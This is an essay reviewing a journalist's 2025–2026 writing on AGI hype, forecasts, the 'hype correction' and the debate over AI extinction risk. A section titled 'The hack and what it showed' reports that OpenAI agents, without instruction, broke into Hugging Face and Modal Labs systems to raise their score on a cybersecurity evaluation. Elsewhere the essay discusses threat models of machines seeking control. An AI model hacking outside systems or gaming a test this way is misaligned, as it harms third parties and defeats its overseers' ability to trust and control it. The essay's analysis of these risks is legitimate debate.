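That is true of humanity as a whole but much less helpful to any one company. A few minutes later, answering a caller angry about data centers, Heaven described AI development as "a race to the bottom" in which companies need to come out on top and treat sustainability as an afterthought. In 2023, Hinton had given him much the same reason for thinking that nobody would stop.

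### GPT-5 and the moving deadline

Heaven's main recent example of people believing in AGI despite contrary evidence was the response to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 after much hype. Many enthusiasts had expected a leap and were disappointed. By Heaven's account, they predicted a later date for AGI rather than conclude that it might be out of reach, or that language models might not lead to it.

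Disappointment with GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it seems that progress had stopped. A product's reception depends on what people expected as well as what it does, and OpenAI had raised expectations so high that a model could improve a lot and still disappoint. Heaven had made a similar point in 2020, when he warned that excitement about GPT-3 was no proof of intelligence.

Moving a prediction back can also be the right response. Alexander's numbers show why. In June 2026 he gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Suppose 2027 ends without it. The 25 percent he had put on the early years is gone, and he has to rescale the remaining 75 percent to make a whole:

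| Alexander's forecast | June 2026 | If there is no AGI by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2034 | 50% | 25/75, or 33% |
| AGI by 2045 | 75% | 50/75, or 67% |
| No AGI by 2045 | 25% | 25/75, or 33% |

His even-odds date was 2034. If his probability is spread evenly between 2034 and 2045, that date moves to about 2039 or 2040. He would have postponed AGI by five years or more, but this would be an honest revision rather than an excuse because he would also have become more doubtful that AGI would arrive by 2045 at all. Heaven's account of the GPT-5 episode shows that the dates moved, but not whether confidence fell too.

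Forecasts are also easy to misread. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, has a superintelligent AI exterminate humanity in 2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, made fun of it by noting that 2027 was about six weeks away. He added that the authors' medians were somewhat later and that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, though the most likely year can still have a low probability.

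None of this makes Alexander's numbers well founded. Pinker, a psychologist, dismissed such estimates as "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Heaven had compared the people who make them to numerologists. Pinker and Heaven may be right that the numbers are mostly judgment. But a person who writes down a definition, a date and a probability lets others check the prediction, which conspiracy theorists seldom do.

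The complaint is much fairer when aimed at people who announce AGI without giving odds. Another Hacker News commenter quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" and that GPT-4.5 had given testers a "feel the AGI" moment. It is hard to see what evidence would count against the second statement.

### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

In a passage that Mind Matters quotes, Heaven reduced the case for AGI to the premise that AI has become very good very fast and will keep getting better. He set aside the objection that it might not. That left the claim, which he rejected with the words "And it's not," that intelligence is a commodity and that more of it comes with the right data, computing power or neural network.

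Other writers have since tried to supply the argument. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is simply what the tests test. Brock also cites some 70 definitions of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter collected from experts, no two of which quite agreed. In Arnold's *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane argues that AI makers think of intelligence too narrowly.

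I think they are probably right that there is no single scale, but this does little to weaken the forecast, because Alexander's definition needs only a list of jobs. There is no single scale of athletic ability either, and a good training program still makes people better at most sports. Researchers can improve a model at law, programming and chemistry by changing its data, computing power or design without saying how much intelligence they have added. The Hacker News commenter who brought up *Situational Awareness* also noted that researchers do this routinely.

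To show that AGI is a dream, Heaven would need a reason why the improvements must stop short of it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), for example, argues that AGI is impossible because engineers would have to model systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. It also responds to the objection that brains are physical systems and computers can in principle do whatever physical systems do. Whether or not the argument works, it is the kind Heaven needs, and his essay does not contain one. Another commenter thought he should have offered one, since he had just quoted Alan Turing, who believed in thinking machines.

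### Who is relying on faith?

Heaven included a reply from one believer in AGI, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who said that the skeptics were the ones relying on faith. If nobody has shown that machines cannot match people, confidence that they never will is also a belief without proof. Heaven had said nearly the same in 2020, when he objected to certainty in either direction, but by 2025 he had moved closer to the skeptics.

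Krueger's reply doesn't establish that AGI is coming. Heaven quoted Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, as saying that "we really don't have any evidence for it". Her claim is too strong, since steady improvement across many tasks is some evidence, but the person predicting a new kind of machine has the heavier burden of proof.

The exchange raises a larger problem with the essay. Explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false. A Hacker News reader asked others to imagine someone in 1900 talking about moon landings and the risk of extinction from atomic weapons. That person would have sounded unhinged but been right. Another reader replied that anyone raising money in 1900 for an imminent moon landing would have been a fraud, even though people did land on the moon in 1969.

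Both readers have a point, because they are judging different things. The causes of a belief matter when the belief is used as evidence. Klein took AGI seriously partly because so many insiders told him it was near. If those insiders talk mainly to one another and their salaries depend on the idea, a hundred of them provide much weaker evidence than a hundred independent witnesses would. Heaven's history helps readers discount such testimony, but it has no bearing on an argument whose steps they can check, such as Hinton's argument that a capable machine would seek control.

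A year later, people were still diagnosing each other's beliefs about AI. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) called skeptics "deniers," a label that groups them with people who reject climate science. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called AI's threat to humanity a story imposed by the AI industry.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Heaven wrote, in his own voice, that they make "wild claims, with little evidence". The complaint about evidence is reasonable, and some people who expect AGI share it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, object to the same arguments in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The doomers'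 usual defense is that direct evidence about machines nobody has built is bound to be scarce, so they have to reason from principles.

"Wild" is a judgment of the conclusion, though, so it is hard to maintain that Heaven respects both camps equally. He lets doomers speak, as he did with Hinton and Krueger, and in 2024 he also explained Emily Bender's octopus argument step by step. He has not done the same for Yudkowsky, whom he presents mainly as part of the history of a myth.

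### AGI as a sales pitch

The claim that company leaders gain most from talk of AGI was not new. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported in March 2025 that many researchers saw the companies' claims as marketing spin. Heaven told Science Friday the following week that companies developing AI for profit would obviously make the biggest claims they could.

He also predicted there that, since so many companies had said AGI was around the corner, someone would soon "just make a definition" and apply the name to whatever they had built. In September 2026, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, did roughly this for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which runs on Nvidia's chips (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI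 had not confirmed the claim, 720 The Voice noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026).

Heaven had expected the maker of a system to label it AGI, but a supplier, Huang, did so instead. The forecast was otherwise good, and it is the best support Heaven has for his complaint about definitions, because nobody can show that Huang was wrong without an agreed definition of AGI.

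Marketing and faith are conflicting explanations, however. An executive who promotes AGI to raise money without believing in it does not hold a belief that resists evidence, while one who sincerely believes in it is not running a con, even if he gets rich. Heaven probably has different people in mind for each explanation, and some people may fit both, but he never says who fits which.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is an awkward case because he criticized "quasi-religious" thinking about AI in 2024, a year before Heaven made the comparison. He wrote that he was "turned off" by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) treats this as a maneuver that makes Amodei's own grand predictions more credible. That may be right, but if boasting and criticizing boasts both count as evidence of salesmanship, nothing an executive writes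 could count against the theory, which is the fault Heaven finds in believers.

### Reprints and replies

Those who shared the essay tended to state its claim more strongly than Heaven had. Mind Matters, whose publisher promotes "human exceptionalism", summarized his view under a headline saying that Silicon Valley's belief in AGI *is* a conspiracy theory. The summary quoted his phrase "a lot like" but left out his admission that the analogy was imperfect, and it added a remark of its own that everything in the universe has limits. Machine Learning Times then reprinted the summary. HOLO called the essay "deeply researched" but credited its thesis to "experts", although the thesis was Heaven's and the experts had supported it.

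The Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) strayed furthest from Heaven's argument. Its full title calls that fear "just another conspiracy theory", but Heaven was mainly criticizing the industry's faith in AGI. The excerpt also omits the sentence in which he says that AGI is only *like* a conspiracy theory, though the magazine's own headline had already dropped the "like".

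The people who expect AGI mostly answered Heaven in comment threads. Alexander wrote his long reply to Pinker instead, a more famous skeptic, and called Pinker's public writing about AI "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). On Hacker News, the bluntest response to Heaven came from a reader who had decided to give up on the magazine's opinion pieces. The reader did not mind disagreeing with an article, but accused this one of "mistaking word soup for an argument".

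## From lowered expectations to questions about extinction (December 2025 to 2026)

On 15 December 2025, six weeks after he compared AGI to a conspiracy theory, Heaven published a calmer essay in MIT Technology Review about the AI that people already had. *The great AI hype correction of 2025* introduced a package of articles. According to *Hype Correction*, the magazine's own account of the package, its staff coined the term "hype correction" for the resetting of expectations around AI.

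Heaven called 2025 "a year of reckoning". He wrote that the heads of the top AI companies couldn't keep their promises that generative AI would replace office workers, bring an age of abundance, make scientific discoveries and help find cures for disease. Surveys showed that business uptake was stalling, and updates to the core technology were "no longer the step changes they once were". GPT-5 was his chief example. He compared language models to smartphones, which changed the world and then settled into yearly upgrades that most people hardly notice.

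He also warned readers against overcorrecting. He pointed to o1 and o3, OpenAI models that reason through a problem before answering, and to its video generator Sora 2, and wrote that this "doesn't sound like hitting a wall to me". (He listed Sora 2 among the models that came before GPT-5, but OpenAI released it afterwards, in September.) He admired the latest models' competition wins in coding and math, as well as Nano Banana Pro, a Google DeepMind image generator that could turn a book chapter into an infographic for free on a phone.

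Some readers will have seen a gloomier version of the essay. *The Great (And Inevitable) AI Hype Correction of 2025* (JL, 2025), a blog post, reposted it below a one-paragraph summary that included the broken promises but none of the praise.

### The evidence for a correction

Heaven wanted to correct the hype about language models more than the hype about AI as a whole. He wrote that it had "become obvious" that language models were not the doorway to AGI. He cited Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that language models learn many specific tasks without seeming to learn the principles behind them. Heaven compared this to learning to solve a thousand algebra problems rather than learning to solve any algebra problem.

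Sutskever is a credible critic because he helped build the technology. He also runs a startup, Safe Superintelligence, which gives him a reason to think the field needs new ideas. But "obvious" is too strong a word for one researcher's judgment of the models of 2025. It is also an odd choice for Heaven, who had said on the radio in April that he had no idea what AGI means.

Heaven was more careful with a widely quoted statistic from a July 2025 report by MIT researchers. Internet Governance Project's *The Coming AI Bust* (2025) quotes the report's finding that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI, despite $30 billion to $40 billion of investment. Heaven explained that the 95 percent were companies that had tried to build a custom AI system and had not taken it beyond a pilot after six months. A company whose pilot was going well but slowly would have counted as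 a failure.

The figure also left out what employees did with AI outside the official pilots. Workers at around 90 percent of the companies surveyed used personal chatbot accounts, but the researchers did not measure the value of this use. The study is therefore decent evidence that custom systems are slow to install, but poor evidence that AI was useless to the companies. Heaven had interpreted GPT-4's exam scores in the same way in 2023, though this figure favored the skeptics.

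He treated a November study by Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, in a similar way. Upwork's researchers gave workplace tasks to agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a job in several steps. The agents ran on leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and failed to complete many straightforward tasks on their own. Success rates "shot up" when the agents worked with people who knew what they were doing. Heaven gave no figures for either condition, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. He also didn't mention that Upwork, which sells access to freelancers, benefits from the finding that AI works best with a skilled human. Still, the agents' failures on their own were awkward for Sam Altman, who had written in January that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025.

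Heaven borrowed an idea from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to explain why chatbots were so popular but had changed the economy so little. A chatbot is better than the average person at giving legal advice or fixing a bug, but not better than an expert. That makes it useful to someone at home with a legal question, but less useful to a law firm, which already employs experts. Heaven wrote "That may change", but then concluded without any time limit that AI "cannot replace humans". His evidence supported the narrower claim that agents could not yet do most jobs unaided.

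He was openly unsure about the money, and if AI was a bubble, he wanted to know which kind. The subprime mortgage bubble left behind debt and overvalued houses, while the dot-com bubble left a working internet and companies such as Google and Amazon. Glenn Hutchins, a private equity investor, offered the reassurance that nearly every new data center has a solvent customer under contract to take all of its output, and that one of the biggest customers is Microsoft, which has the best credit rating in the world. That should comfort anyone who has lent money to the builder, but it leaves open Heaven's question of whether Microsoft will find enough paying users.

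His hopeful example was Synthesia, which makes video avatars for businesses. Nathan Benaich, an investor, admitted he had once thought there was no market for it. By late 2025 the company had about 55,000 corporate customers, revenue of about $150 million a year and a valuation of $4 billion. But one surprise success is weak evidence about an entire industry, and a valuation of almost 27 times yearly revenue can itself raise worries about a bubble.

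Heaven ended the essay by arguing that generative AI had "barely got going", since researchers had laid the groundwork for deep learning, the technology behind it, only in the 1980s. He did not draw the doomers' conclusion from that, but Garrison Lovely, another contributor to the package, let them draw it. Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others about why they were still worried after GPT-5. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, he called it "a weird time to be an AI doomer".

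### What happened to the step changes

Heaven had asked in the essay how people would view the technology "a year or five from now". Within months, his claim about step changes looked weaker.

His argument was shaky even when he made it, because one smaller update after a large one is weak evidence of a trend. He relied mainly on GPT-5, but by his own account OpenAI's earlier models o1 and o3 had introduced the industry to "a whole new paradigm".

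The companies made larger claims in 2026. In late April Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding flaws in software, and later Anthropic and then OpenAI announced breakthroughs in mathematics. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, whom Heaven had interviewed or discussed in *What is AI?*, reviewed these announcements in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), an opinion piece for his magazine, and argued that the mathematics was less new than it seemed. Their objection is more relevant to how much the results matter to mathematicians than to whether the models had improved, because a model can get much better at mathematics before it finds anything new.

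Heaven sounded more impressed by June 2026. In a talk at SXSW London called "Five things you need to know about AI", a title he had also used there the year before, he called AI for science "a very big deal". Six months earlier, he had listed scientific discoveries among the promises that company heads couldn't keep. The line about step changes is therefore easier to defend as a description of how GPT-5 felt to users than of where the technology was heading.

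If Anthropic's claim about Mythos is right, it also counts against Karpathy's rule that chatbots do not beat experts. But it would be an exception in only one skilled trade, and Karpathy's explanation for the small effect on the economy still works if the rule holds in most skilled trades.

The claim that language models do not lead to AGI is harder to test this way. Mathematics and the search for software flaws suit these models unusually well, because a computer can often check their answers and flag errors to them. Few office jobs allow similar checks, so a model could outdo experts in mathematics and finding software flaws and still be unable to run a business or look after a patient.

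None of this contradicts what Heaven wrote about money, since a company can build a model that outdoes security experts and still fail to earn back the cost of its data centers. The limits he found in the MIT study also still apply, because they concern how the researchers counted.

Heaven was close to right about the public mood. He had asked what would be left "when the wow factor is gone", and *People really hate AI. So why can't they get enough?* (MIT Technology Review, October 2026) partly answers him. It reports Pew Research Center surveys in which more US adults thought AI was bad for society than good, and 71 percent opposed a data center in their area, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear power plant. Yet half of US adults used chatbots, more than double the share in 2023. Roughly the same thing happened with smartphones, which people complain about and keep using, though they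 did not have to live near the factories.

### The hack and what it showed

In February 2026 Heaven wrote about agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots. By late July there had been a more serious incident, in which several of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Nobody had told them to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

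In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to slow the development of language models, citing dangers that included cyberattacks, bioterrorism and severe economic damage. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all agreed. Heaven responded on 14 September in MIT Technology Review's *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?* (2026), and he was clearly suspicious of their agreement. Only a few months earlier, Musk and Altman had been attacking each other's reputations in court. Heaven argued that the hack behind the alarm was the work of a model whose training had gone wrong, not one that had become too clever. He thought a slowdown would mostly give the companies time to fix their own problems, and that real safety would require them to be much more open about what they were doing.

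This argument is better than his 2023 explanation, "AI doom follows AI hype", because it starts from a particular event and its cause. The suspicion about motives is weaker. Axios reported on 30 July that OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Staff were therefore asking for a slowdown about six weeks before the chief executives did, so the executives did not invent the idea to escape bad press, though they may have found it convenient. The pause in training is consistent with either explanation, because a company has to stop and repair a faulty model whether or not it fears the model.

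A week later Gebru and Bender went further and treated all of the season's events as marketing, including the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents that Anthropic disclosed proudly and Meta grudgingly. They argued that when independent experts examined the hacking, they found it was the result of poor security. Bianet (2026), a Turkish news site that published a translation, wrote that their main complaint was that talk of "superintelligence" and "rogue models" shifts responsibility from the companies to their products.

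They are right about responsibility, and would be even if the models were as capable as the companies say. The owner of a dangerous dog is liable for its bites however strong the dog is. Heaven shares their suspicion of the companies, but his remark about AI for science shows that he doesn't share their opinion of the technology.

A doomer would be alarmed by Heaven's reassuring-sounding explanation that the training went wrong, because doomers have always worried that training will produce a machine that pursues something its makers did not intend. When Hinton told Heaven in 2023 that machines would seek control, he had reasoning but no observations to support it. The agents at OpenAI broke into two companies in pursuit of a score.

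That is one observation of roughly the kind Hinton lacked, though a small one, because the agents were pursuing a test result and OpenAI could still switch them off. Heaven's reading will hold if such faults prove easy to find and fix before a model does harm. If they persist as models get better at hacking, the distinction between a defective model and a dangerous one will matter little.

### "Am I going to die?"

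By then the argument had reached people who didn't follow AI closely. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", had more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he said, putting the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent.

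MIT Technology Review held an online event for subscribers on whether AI would really kill everyone, and readers sent in more questions than the 30-minute session could cover. Heaven and Grace Huckins, a reporter on his desk, answered some of the rest in *Could AI really kill us all? Your questions, answered.* (2026), which the magazine published on 18 September. In the opening question, a reader asked whether they were going to die. Huckins signed the first of the two answers, so the second is Heaven's.

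Heaven put the chance that AI would kill any particular reader above zero. He said an unlucky person could be caught in a strange accident, such as an attack on critical infrastructure by a swarm of AI agents, and admitted that this no longer seemed as far-fetched as it once had. He thought a new pathogen designed with AI and an economic collapse that led to war and famine were also possible but unlikely. Asked whether AI would kill everyone, he said no, and that the situations in which it could belonged to apocalyptic science fiction.

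He had said much the same in his June talk, when he called extinction scenarios "dystopian science fiction", spoke of AGI "propaganda" and granted that many nearer-term fears about AI had come true. So the events of the summer changed his views on cyberattacks but not on extinction.

Huckins began from similar facts. AI-equipped drones were already killing people in Ukraine, and she expected AI-assisted attacks on hospitals to claim victims before long. She too thought it unlikely that AI would kill everyone, and joked that she had not started hoarding canned food or befriending billionaires with bunkers. But the doomers' forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and how hard it would be to control, had in her view been uncomfortably accurate in recent years. She wrote that this was reason enough to take them seriously, though it did not mean their worst prediction would come true.

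The difference between "unlikely" and "no" matters. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, more than enough to justify slowing an industry down. If the chance is zero, a slowdown needs some other justification. Heaven may only have meant that the chance was too small to bother a worried reader with, but taken literally, his answer expresses the sort of certainty he had objected to in 2020.

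Heaven could reasonably argue that killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people, because some live in remote places, survivors take precautions, and nothing directs a pathogen or a famine at the people it has missed. That argument fits the scenarios in his answer, which are all accidents, misuse or knock-on effects. But the doomers have in mind a machine more capable than people that has its own reasons to remove them and keeps trying. To rule that out, Heaven would have to show that nobody will build such a machine, or that it would not behave that way.

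Huckins's argument from the doomers' record does not settle this either. People who correctly predicted that models would improve quickly and misbehave deserve some trust about the next few years. But extinction is a much larger claim, and their past predictions have not tested it.
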